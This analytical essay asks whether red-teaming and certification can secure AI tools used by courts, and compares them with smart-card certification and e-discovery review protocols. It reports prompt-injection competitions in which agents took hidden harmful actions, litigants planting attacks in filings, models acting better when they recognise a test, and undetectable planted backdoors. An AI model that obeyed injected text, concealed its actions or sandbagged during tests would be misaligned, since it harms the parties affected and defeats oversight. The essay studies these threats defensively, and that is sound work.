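The largest competition ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and targeted AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as email or databases to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and attackers beat every model in every setting.

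A litigant would place attacks in material that the agent reads. Such attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attempts to persuade the agent directly. The prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per successful attack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to attacks through outside material. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply gave the user no sign of having done so. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus, attacks succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

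For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of tries, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas. They had more information than a litigant would, because the competition let them see the whole conversation before attacking and told them exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind.

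Two of the researchers' follow-up tests matter for a litigant, who gets only one chance with the real court. When they repeated successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to beat. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A litigant who didn't know which model a court used could practise on the most resistant one available and have a fair chance against the rest.

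### Current models

By autumn 2026, attacks carried over from the human competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, then used AI models as the attackers in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

Researchers built 100 scenarios in which a model was doing one task, such as booking a tutoring session, when it read text that the attacker had written. The attack succeeded if the model then carried out an unrelated action exactly as the attacker wanted. Sixteen AI agents shared notes on each scenario and had 320 tries between them. The researchers switched off the filters that normally surround the Gemini models.

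| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted: weak attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 tries | Strong attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Strong attacker, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

A tester who used the weak attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. One who used the strong attacker but stopped at 150 tries would have found only 13 of the 34 scenarios that this attacker eventually broke, and nothing suggests that 34 was the limit. The last two models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Courts that want to keep filings on their own computers may prefer such models, but these two resisted almost no attacks.

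The setting matters as much as the number of tries. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded. In a restricted coding environment, 200 tries at an attack all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If every try had had the same independent chance of success, at least one of ten would have succeeded 86% of the time. Some targets must therefore be much easier to attack than others. A certificate with a single percentage for "prompt injection" would hide the differences between both settings and targets.

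*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) comes closer to a court's use of AI because it tested models that generate compliance documents. Attacks succeeded on average 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% of the time against the older GPT-4o. Four kinds of attack each succeeded at most 5% of the time against Sonnet 5, so other kinds accounted for most of its average. Against GPT-4o, attacks aimed at falsifying the document always succeeded, while attempts to override the model's instructions succeeded in 30% of trials. A litigant would mostly want to falsify documents, so testing GPT-4o with only override attacks would have understated the risk.

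### When the red team finds nothing

When a red team finds no flaw, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the team would have found a flaw if there was one. Suppose a court thinks there is an even chance that a tool has an exploitable flaw. If the team would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. If it would find one 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 41%. Courts seldom know this rate. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test that finds nothing can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

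Red-teamers vary greatly in skill. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the four families of attack that carried over most widely between scenarios each came from a different person. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive told him that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. A small court system may not be able to hire such people.

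A long list of successful attacks can also mislead. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of attacks may contain the same one many times over, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A vendor that reports finding and fixing 5,000 attacks may have fixed only a handful of distinct ones.

The findings also go out of date. A vendor may replace the model behind a tool, and the replacement may be less secure. On *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through outside material, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. Even a tool that never changes becomes easier to attack as the attackers' models improve. With the same number of tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 76% of the weak attacker's attempts but only 34% of the strong one's,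 so a certificate issued when only the weak attacker existed would now greatly overstate the model's security.

A hired red team also has different goals from those of a litigant. Competitions have paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for the shortest successful text, and the targets were mostly forbidden actions, such as leaking data or making a payment. A litigant wants the summary in one case to lean slightly in their favour. Most exercises would not count lawful influence, such as a calm tone, as a success. A red team working for a court would have to test for such influence, with a criterion such as "the summary favours the side that wrote more calmly".

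A vendor's interests shape what people hear about red-teaming results. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks, and that the company's report placed this inconspicuously below a reassuring headline. Both claims may be accurate, since they can rest on different tests. A litigant's lawyer would read the whole report, but a court clerk choosing a product might not.

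A model that recognised a test could behave better in it than on a real filing, and the certificate would then describe only how the model behaves during testing. Courts may also find it harder to detect the difference later. The British government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

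### A backdoor that testing cannot find

A red team is least likely to find a weakness that the vendor planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, so that no efficient test of the model's outputs will reveal it.

A developer can use digital signatures to hide a backdoor in a model. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one in a practical amount of time. The developer adds to an ordinary model a hidden check for a valid signature in small details of the input. The model gives the answer the key holder wants if it finds one, and otherwise answers normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference,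 so testing more inputs would not help.

The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the tester has realistic computing power and sees only the model's answers. A reviewer who reads the code could notice the check. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who has the complete model and its training data, because the developer tampered only with the random numbers used in training. They proved this only for a technique called learning over random features, not for the large language models that courts use. Still, the result shows that even extensive testing may not expose a dishonest vendor.

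A vendor with many customers would lose its business if anyone discovered such a backdoor, so an employee who sells the key is perhaps a more likely threat than the company. Simpler backdoors are already practical, as the one planted in a small Whisper model showed. Courts may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites follow-up work on this from 2025 by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues. A court could also reformat each filing before the model reads it, which would invalidate a signature hidden in spacing or punctuation but not one hidden in the choice of words.

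### The case for red-teaming

Defenders of red-teaming can say that it measures how much effort an attack takes, which a validation study does not, even if it doesn't prove a system secure. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, says that the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules and several hours for a later generation of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still found weaknesses in every system they tested.

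A court can compare the cost of an attack with the amount in dispute. Ten hours of an expert's time at $300 an hour would cost $3,000. That is too much to spend on winning a $1,000 dispute, but it is about 2% of what the worker claimed in the Parauapebas case. The cost per case would be small for a party that litigates often, such as an insurer, which could use one successful attack in hundreds of cases.

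Repeated exercises can also show a trend if the attackers and scenarios stay the same. Against the strong attacker's first 150 tries, four successive Gemini models resisted 3%, 31%, 34% and 87% of attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports several rounds of Gray Swan's competition on attacks through outside material between late 2025 and August 2026. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes that resistance to these attacks improved again in the version after Mythos 5. However, people choose their own targets in open competitions, so a lower success rate from one round to the next may partly reflect who took part.

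The strongest practical reason for red-teaming is that a developer can repair a flaw before a litigant finds it. The repair then needs to be tested with new attacks, because a model trained against the known ones may only have learned to recognise them and would almost certainly pass a retest that used them.

### Who asks for red-teaming?

Official bodies have mostly encouraged red-teaming without requiring it of courts. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends it in voluntary guidance on generative AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a pilot that NIST ran in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. Any adult living in the United States could enter the pilot's online qualifying round. A similar exercise in Singapore looked for cultural and language bias across nine countries. Open recruitment suits courts well because many of the people who will try to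 influence a court's tool are litigants without lawyers or technical training.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. That duty concerns large-scale risks from the model itself. A court's summarising tool built on such a model falls under the separate rules for high-risk systems, which require resistance to attack but do not explicitly require adversarial testing.

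## Have certificates in other fields survived motivated attackers?

The EU will require AI tools for judges to resist attack, but it lets the tools' providers check this themselves. Makers of bank cards, passports and electronic identity cards have long worked under a stricter system, in which an independent laboratory attacks the product and a public body issues the certificate. Certified chips have mostly kept attacks expensive, although researchers have found serious flaws that the laboratories missed for years.

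### How Common Criteria works

Most of these chips have certificates under an international standard for testing the security of products. The countries that recognise one another's certificates developed the standard, and Common Criteria (2022) is its latest major revision. An evaluation has four steps:

1. The developer writes a security target, a document that defines the product and its version, the threats it must withstand, and the functions meant to withstand them.
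2. The developer chooses an assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. At a higher level, evaluators examine the design and the tests more closely, but the product need not do anything more.
3. An accredited laboratory, which the developer pays, checks the product against the security target and then tries to break it. This last part is the vulnerability analysis, which has its own scale from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.
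4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The level of vulnerability analysis determines how capable an attacker the product must resist. At AVA_VAN.2, that is an attacker with "basic" potential. According to the Swedish certification body FMV, evaluators at that level do not consider attacks that need moderate potential or more. They report remaining weaknesses only if an attacker one band above basic could use them. A certificate can therefore be accurate even if a better-equipped attacker could break the product.

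PSA Certified (2024), which covers chips in connected devices, limits its assurance by giving the laboratory a fixed amount of time and concentrating on software attacks that can spread to many devices.

### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators score attacks on smart cards with a points system from *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They give each attack one score for the effort of finding it and another for the effort of repeating it on another card with written instructions, then add the two.

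| Factor | Scores nothing | Scores most | Most points for finding | Most points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | No special skill | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public information | Facts that only a few of the developer's staff know | 9 | 5 |
| Access | Fewer than 10 cards | More than 100 cards | 3 | 6 |
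| Equipment | None | Several kinds of custom-made equipment | 7 | 8 |

The industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) lists a total score of 16 to 20 as basic, 21 to 24 as enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 as moderate, and 31 or more as high. If the easiest attack on a card scores 23, the card resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential but not those with moderate potential.

ENISA expects testing a new chip at the highest level to take one person about three months. Evaluators have to estimate from partial results how much effort longer attacks would take. The developer can challenge a score before certification, and if the developer and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides. The people a successful attack would harm, who in a trial would include the opposing party, have no part in the discussion.

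### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

An RSA key, which people use to sign and encrypt data, depends on two secret prime numbers. Their product, N, is public. Anyone who can work out the primes from N can sign as the owner. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that software from the chipmaker Infineon built every prime p in the same way:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

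Here "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is known, so only k and a are secret. Because M is almost as large as p, few values of k and a are possible. In the shortest keys, a 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness. For the common 2048-bit keys, one processor core would need at most about 100 years to find the primes, and thousands of cores could share the work.

The researchers recovered the formula from the keys that the chips produced, without seeing the source code. The flaw, known as ROCA, had been in chips with EAL5+ certificates since at least 2012, and the researchers estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. In 2013, *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* had already reported 184 broken keys from certified government cards.

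Estonia was badly exposed because its citizens use identity cards to sign documents, bank and vote online. Nemec and colleagues found 71,417 vulnerable keys in a sample of 130,152 citizens. They had told Infineon in February 2017, but according to *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV, they informed the country's information system authority (RIA) on 30 August. In November the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. RIA had developed a software update that cardholders could install from home, and about 330,000 cards had it within a month (RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017)).

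Officials had first argued that large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable because breaking one card would cost €80,000 and breaking all 750,000 would cost €60 billion. On the blog cr.yp.to (2017), the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange replied that the real cost was thousands of times lower. According to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017), they suggested that fast graphics cards could cut the average electricity cost of breaking a key to about $2,000. That saving per key is much smaller than the overall reduction they claimed, and part of the difference may be that an attacker could swing an election without breaking every card.

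Infineon answered that Germany's information security office had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. Nemec and colleagues criticised the scoring system because it gives extra points to a product whose design is hard to obtain. Under ENISA's table, secrecy alone can add nine points to the rated difficulty of finding an attack. Secrecy also keeps away independent researchers who might report the flaw, and the table does not account for this effect.

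### EUCLEAK and eighty evaluations

Many chips use a new secret number to sign each message. In Infineon's software, some steps of the calculation took longer for some numbers than for others. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, recorded these differences with an electromagnetic probe held just above a chip. From them he could work out the secret number, and then the owner's permanent key.

Roche practised on a card that let him choose the keys, then extracted a key from a YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in. An attacker needs only a few minutes with the device, then up to a day of computing. Roche's basic equipment cost about €10,000, and the project took two years, with long breaks. The flaw he exploited had existed for about 14 years and had gone undetected in about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

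A chip certified at AVA_VAN.5 should withstand any attack that scores below 31 on ENISA's scale, but this attack scores 22, which is enhanced-basic. Finding it scores roughly 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, and repeating it scores 3, 2 and 4. Harsher assumptions raise the total to about 26. A certification body might score the attack differently, but would struggle to justify nine more points.

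If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be 0.95^80, or about 1.7%. The evaluations more likely repeated one another. Laboratories share lists of known attacks, and a talk at the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012) described choosing which attacks to try as some of the field's most important work. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the calculation he broke, so his attack was unlikely to be on any list. Published defences for language models failed in a similar way when attackers stopped using the standard set of attacks.

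### California's voting machines

Elections resemble trials more closely than payments do, because rival parties want opposite errors from the same machine. California had already approved its electronic voting systems when Debra Bowen became Secretary of State in January 2007. State law required periodic reviews of approved systems (California Secretary of State, 2007), and Bowen ordered a review of all of them. Government Technology's *Findings Released in California's Top-to-Bottom Voting System Review* reports that Matthew Bishop and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, led the technical teams.

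The review ended on 27 July. A week later Bowen withdrew approval from three systems and then approved them again with added security conditions, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*. Scoop's *Paper Ballots For California!*, a repost from a blog that opposed the machines, quotes her calling their security mechanisms "inadequate". The repost also says that a single insider could tamper with one machine and affect an entire election without detection. Official reviewers have better access than a voter, so their success is weak evidence of what a voter could do, but election staff and the vendors' employees would have had similar access.

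According to Government Technology, California could withdraw approval of a voting system only for elections at least six months away. Bowen acted two days before the deadline for the presidential primary on 5 February 2008. The vendor of Los Angeles County's system failed to submit it in time for the California review, although the county planned to use it in 2008. These details matter for courts because a power to withdraw approval is weak if a vendor can delay the inspection that would justify using it.

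Bowen later withdrew approval from another system, and in 2009 she sponsored a bill requiring vendors to report newly discovered flaws to the state (California Secretary of State). Without such a requirement, a vendor that knows of a flaw can leave others to find it.

### HAWK and the falling cost of attacks

HAWK is a digital signature method intended to withstand quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It had reached the third round of a competition for US standards after two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found with one researcher in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

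The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to break but would need keys twice as long to give the intended security. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK was a candidate that nobody had deployed, so no certificate failed. The competition exists to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on a method. But the attack should worry certifiers because it needed so little human expertise. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the branch of cryptography that HAWK uses. Several AI agents worked in parallel, and one dismissed the crucial idea before another showed that it worked.

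Under ENISA's rules, an attack that takes an expert more than a month to find gets ten points for time and expertise. If a proficient operator finds one in 60 hours, it gets four. The six-point difference is enough to move an attack from the bottom of the high band to the bottom of the moderate band, even though the chip has not changed. An evaluator might add back a point or two for the cost of the AI model. ENISA expects to revise its points table from time to time as tools become cheaper and more powerful, but a certificate already issued would still rest on the old estimate.

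### Why attacks on smart cards stay expensive

Certified hardware has a better record than these failures suggest. An attacker who uses EUCLEAK must obtain each device, open it and make a separate recording for every secret it holds. In 2021 Roche's company extracted a key from Google's Titan login device, but this took about ten hours of physical access. Roche still advises people to use the affected login devices, because without one they would be more exposed to attackers who steal passwords remotely. ROCA was worse because an attacker needed only a public key, not access to the card.

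The evidence on payment cards is thin. Nemec and colleagues tested 13 cards, six of them with Infineon chips, from four European countries and found no vulnerable keys. With no failures in six cards, the true share of vulnerable cards among those with Infineon chips could be as high as 39%. The payment industry had approved the flawed software, so these cards avoided the flaw because they did not use that software to make their keys.

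A narrow function helps to make a device hard to attack. A secure chip makes and stores keys, signs documents and does little else, which leaves evaluators less to examine and attackers less to exploit. Its specification is also precise, so an evaluator and an attacker can agree on whether a key has leaked.

Paid, accredited laboratories remove many ordinary faults, but outside researchers found the ROCA and EUCLEAK flaws. The damage depended on what could be done after certification. Estonia could suspend its cards affected by ROCA and update them remotely, whereas most chips with the EUCLEAK flaw cannot receive Infineon's repair. ENISA notes that issuers normally replace a generation of cards after three to five years, which limits how long a flaw stays in use.

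### Would these conditions hold for a court's AI tools?

| Condition | Transcription system | DNA program | Language model that reads filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow function | Yes, speech to text | Yes, but the analyst chooses settings | No |
| Precise specification | Mostly, if the speech is audible | Partly, since no ratio is the true one | No, since many summaries are acceptable |
| Independent laboratory | Feasible | Feasible, but developers wrote much of the evidence | Feasible for hidden commands, harder for slant |
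| Surveillance after issue | Feasible if the court keeps the audio | Feasible if experts may share what they find | Difficult, because a slanted summary looks normal |
| Power to withdraw | Useful, since the court can transcribe again | Useful, since a laboratory can recalculate | Weak once a judge has ruled |

A transcription system comes closest to meeting the conditions. A security target could define the attacker as someone who has a copy of the model and a loudspeaker in the courtroom but cannot alter the recording. A laboratory could test whether such an attacker can add or remove words in the transcript. It would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor replaced the model, and new models come out much more often than new generations of bank cards.

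The likely attacker of a DNA program is the person operating it. An analyst needs only minutes and ordinary skill to try several thresholds, so the attack would rate as very easy under ENISA's scoring, and improving the software would not make it harder. The security target would have to name the analyst as a possible attacker, specify the software version and thresholds, and require a record of every run. A laboratory that used other laboratories' settings, as the prosecution's expert did in the Hillary case, would then be using an uncertified configuration. Smart-card certificates already name an exact chip and software version.

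A model that reads filings would do badly on ENISA's scale even if attacks were hard to find. If an expert needed more than a month and specialised equipment to find a paragraph that sways the model, that work would score 13 points. If any litigant could then paste the paragraph into a brief in a few minutes, repeating the attack would add only 2 points, for an ordinary computer. The total of 15 is below the lowest band. The score would rise if each filing needed its own attack, or if the court kept secret which model it used, but a party could discover the model, and many attacks carry over between models.

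The model's vendor might have the tool evaluated in parts, as card makers do. Testing a new product at the highest level takes one to three months if its chip is already certified, because the laboratory can build on the chip's evaluation. Testing of a court product could build on tests of the underlying language model in the same way, but only while that model stayed unchanged and the court used it for the tested purpose.

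Withdrawal would also do less good. Estonia could identify the vulnerable cards by checking every public key. A court that stopped using a summarising tool would need to find out which rulings had relied on its output and what the judges would have decided without it. Hundreds of the Horizon convictions stood for more than four years after the High Court's ruling on the software.

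## What would an acceptance test open to both sides look like?

The people who would be harmed if a bank card's security were broken have no say in how a laboratory tests the card. In American civil cases, opposing parties have argued since the early 2010s about how to test the software that sorts documents, and many have negotiated a test together. Their agreements are the closest thing now in use to an acceptance test that both sides shape.

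### How lawyers check a document search

A company in a large lawsuit may hold millions of emails and files, and must give its opponent the relevant ones. In technology-assisted review, its lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from their choices to sort the rest. In generative AI review, a newer method, the lawyers write a prompt explaining what is relevant, and a language model judges each document. With both methods, the party that runs the tool gains when the tool misses a damaging document.

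Measuring recall exactly would require reading every document, so lawyers instead read a random sample of the discarded ones. The share of that sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

Suppose a search finds 16,000 relevant documents and discards 80,000. The lawyers read 2,000 of the discarded ones and find 20 that are relevant, an elusion rate of 1%. The search therefore missed about 800 documents:

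recall ≈ 16,000 ÷ (16,000 + 800) ≈ 95%

With a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate is about 0.6% to 1.5%. The search may have missed between 490 and 1,230 documents, so recall is between 93% and 97%.

The elusion rate is misleading on its own. If a company holds a million documents and 10,000 are relevant, a tool that discards all million has an elusion rate of only 1%, but its recall is zero.

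The estimate also depends on who decides what is relevant. In litigation over military earplugs, the two sides met several times but could not agree how many documents in the elusion sample were relevant, so they agreed to extra review by the defendants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, *Pretrial Order No. 44*, 2020). If an opponent had counted 60 relevant documents in the sample above instead of 20, the estimate of missed documents would have risen to 2,400 and recall would have dropped to 87%.

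### When recall is high and the evidence is missing

Recall counts every relevant document equally, but a lawsuit can depend on a handful. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) uses a patent dispute between Qualcomm and Broadcom as its main example. Qualcomm denied taking part in an industry group that set technical standards. At trial, Broadcom showed that Qualcomm had failed to hand over 21 emails that a Qualcomm employee had received from the group's mailing list. Qualcomm had not used sorting software, but software could have missed the same emails.

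Suppose those 21 emails are among the 800 missed documents in the example. Recall is still 95%, but a random sample of 2,000 of the 80,000 discarded documents has about a 41% chance of containing any of them. The lawyers would have to read a random sample of about 10,600 to raise that chance to 95%.

An average can also hide poor performance on a whole category of documents. In an example from Guha and colleagues, 800 reports and 200 emails are relevant, and the search finds 700 of the reports and 50 of the emails. Overall recall is 75%, which many courts would accept, but recall for emails is 25%. When Epic Games sued Apple, Epic argued that 2.2 million of 3.8 million documents were versions of one automatically generated email. By counting them, Apple could report recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents.

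The remedy is to sample each category separately. If the 150 missed emails are among 10,000 discarded emails in a pile of 80,000 documents, a random sample of 2,000 from the whole pile would include about four of them, while a random sample of 2,000 from the discarded emails alone would include about 30. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that a category may contain too few relevant documents to measure.

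Many companies also narrow the collection with search terms before the software processes it. If the search terms keep 80% of the relevant documents and the software finds 90% of those, the combined recall is 72%, but a sample drawn only from what the software discarded would give an estimate of 90%. A special master (a neutral whom the court appoints to manage part of a case) addressed this in an antitrust case by letting the defendants rely on the search terms they had chosen, subject to a test covering both stages, according to Sidley's *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*.

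### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The protocol that later cases have borrowed most comes from a price-fixing suit against chicken producers. The order is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), and it sets out a test with five steps:

1. The party that ran the search draws 500 random documents from those it marked relevant, 500 from those a person marked irrelevant, and 2,000 from those the software excluded without human review.
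2. It mixes all 3,000 together. A lawyer who knows the case judges each one without knowing which group it came from or how anyone marked it before.
3. The party estimates its recall from the results.
4. It gives the opponent and the special master the estimate, a table of the lawyer's decisions, and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it had not already produced, except privileged ones.
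5. The two sides try to agree whether the search is complete. If they can't, the special master decides, and either side may ask the judge to review the decision. If too many important documents remain, the search continues and the test may be repeated.

Suppose reviewers marked 20,000 documents as relevant, and the expert agrees about 400 of the 500 sampled, so the search found about 16,000 relevant documents. Reviewers marked 10,000 as irrelevant, and the expert disagrees about 50 of the 500 sampled, which adds about 1,000 missed documents. The software excluded 80,000, and 20 of the 2,000 sampled are relevant, which adds about 800. Recall is 16,000 ÷ 17,800, or about 90%. Counting only the documents the software missed would have given about 95%.

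According to the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate search but does not prove one. The decision also depends on whether the missed documents are new and important or only duplicate what the opponent already has. The opponent sees the missed documents that the sample turned up, which partly solves the problem of the 21 emails. The same test applies to a party that used only human reviewers, with a sample of 2,500 from the documents they rejected.

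The protocol has weaknesses that a motivated party could exploit. The expert may be one of the producing party's own lawyers. The opponent receives the documents this lawyer judged relevant but not those judged irrelevant, so it cannot check the judgments that matter most. The protocol also assumes that the search terms left an adequate collection.

The special master in the Broiler Chicken case was Maura Grossman, an expert on document review. Grossman (2021) wrote in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools* that in a perfect world a recognised body would certify review tools and the protocols for testing them, but that no organisation had taken this on. The Broiler Chicken test therefore shows only that one search in one case was good enough, and the next case needs its own test.

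### What the party running the search can manipulate

Guha and colleagues looked for ways to sabotage a document search, as security researchers do with computer systems, and found six. A party can:

- train the software on a sample that teaches it to ignore some kind of document
- alter documents so that the software misreads them, for example by using poor text recognition that introduces spelling mistakes
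- combine several of the opponent's requests in one model, so that the largest request drowns out the others
- stop training or reviewing just before the software reaches the damaging documents
- report only overall figures
- choose an algorithm that it knows from earlier lawsuits to be bad at the documents it wants to hide

They demonstrated the fourth method with a small simulation, in which they hid two relevant documents about the standards group among 1,329 irrelevant emails and gave the software one of the two to learn from. It classified the other as irrelevant with high confidence until about the 400th round of labelling. A party that stopped earlier would have missed the document without doing anything visibly wrong. The test used one simple model, so the exact number of rounds means little, but other systems could plausibly show the same pattern.

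Courts can already punish some of these methods. Altering a document to fool the software resembles tampering with evidence. Combining requests, stopping early and reporting only averages are probably acceptable gamesmanship unless the party misrepresents the search. Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse is possible but preventable, partly because opponents can find hidden documents through witness interviews and further searches, as Broadcom did. They acknowledge that nobody has good data on how common abuse is. Broadcom's success is weak reassurance, since undiscovered abuse would not appear in case reports.

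### Protocols for generative AI review

In February 2025 the federal employment-discrimination agency and Tesla submitted a proposed order for their lawsuit. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission vs. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a party that wants generative AI to replace lawyers' review must first try to agree with its opponent on the technology and on a statistically sound way to measure recall. It must also disclose enough about the tool for the opponent to make informed decisions in that negotiation. A party may not withhold a document it knows is relevant just because the software missed it.

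The parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright suit by authors against a maker of AI chips and models, went much further in July 2026. Twigger, in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, describes an appendix under which a party that uses AI to decide what to produce must:

- identify each model, its version and where it runs
- hand over every prompt, and show any change to a prompt within three business days
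- keep logs of how the prompts developed
- check for hallucination and misclassification, and have a person confirm decisions about privilege
- sample the documents the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points
- report recall, precision (the share of the documents it marked relevant that really are) and elusion

A party may withhold a trade-secret prompt, but the opposing lawyers can still inspect it. Under the order, elusion "shall not exceed 3%", according to Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts*. If elusion is higher, the parties must meet and correct the problem. The two-point margin of error requires a sample of about 2,400 documents, compared with about 385 for the five-point margin that Twigger describes as common.

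Twigger, a discovery lawyer, would never have agreed to these terms, which go far beyond what the federal rules require. She suspects that the defence lawyers, who also represent OpenAI in similar cases, thought an agreement would cost less than fighting over each question. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) also expresses surprise that the parties agreed to share all their prompts.

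Parties that have not agreed to such terms may get very little information. A judge in the same federal district decided *Schulte v. LinkedIn* within a week or so of the Cerebras order. LinkedIn had narrowed its files with 25 search strings and let an AI tool, Relativity aiR, make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human checkers. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that the judge refused because the plaintiffs had not shown a "specific deficiency" in the search.

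The ruling is circular for the opponent, because an elusion estimate is one of the main ways to find a deficiency. The Horizon defendants were in a similar position, since they had to identify errors in a system they could not inspect. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a party should negotiate access at the start of a case. The LinkedIn parties had agreed on their terms in 2023, without any provision for generative AI.

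A day after the LinkedIn ruling, another judge in the district was more receptive. The Federal Trade Commission doubted that only 10% of the documents Uber had reviewed were relevant. The judge ordered Uber to hand over 300 random documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant when they first trained the software, as eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports. If 5% of the documents marked irrelevant were actually relevant, a sample that size would contain about 15 of them on average. Uber objected that the sample would reveal its lawyers' thinking. The judge replied that the same argument would protect the relevant documents too, so nobody would ever produce anything. The judge refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85% because the deadline was 11 days away.

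Under the Uber order, the opponent reads some rejected documents for itself, which corrects a flaw in the Broiler Chicken protocol. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), writing from the employers' side, describe the disclosure of such documents as one of the most contentious issues in document review. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, think courts are likely to differ on when an opponent may examine the review process, unless an agreed protocol settles the matter. They leave open whether courts will order disclosure of the written reasons that Relativity aiR generates for each decision.

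### A test that both sides help to design

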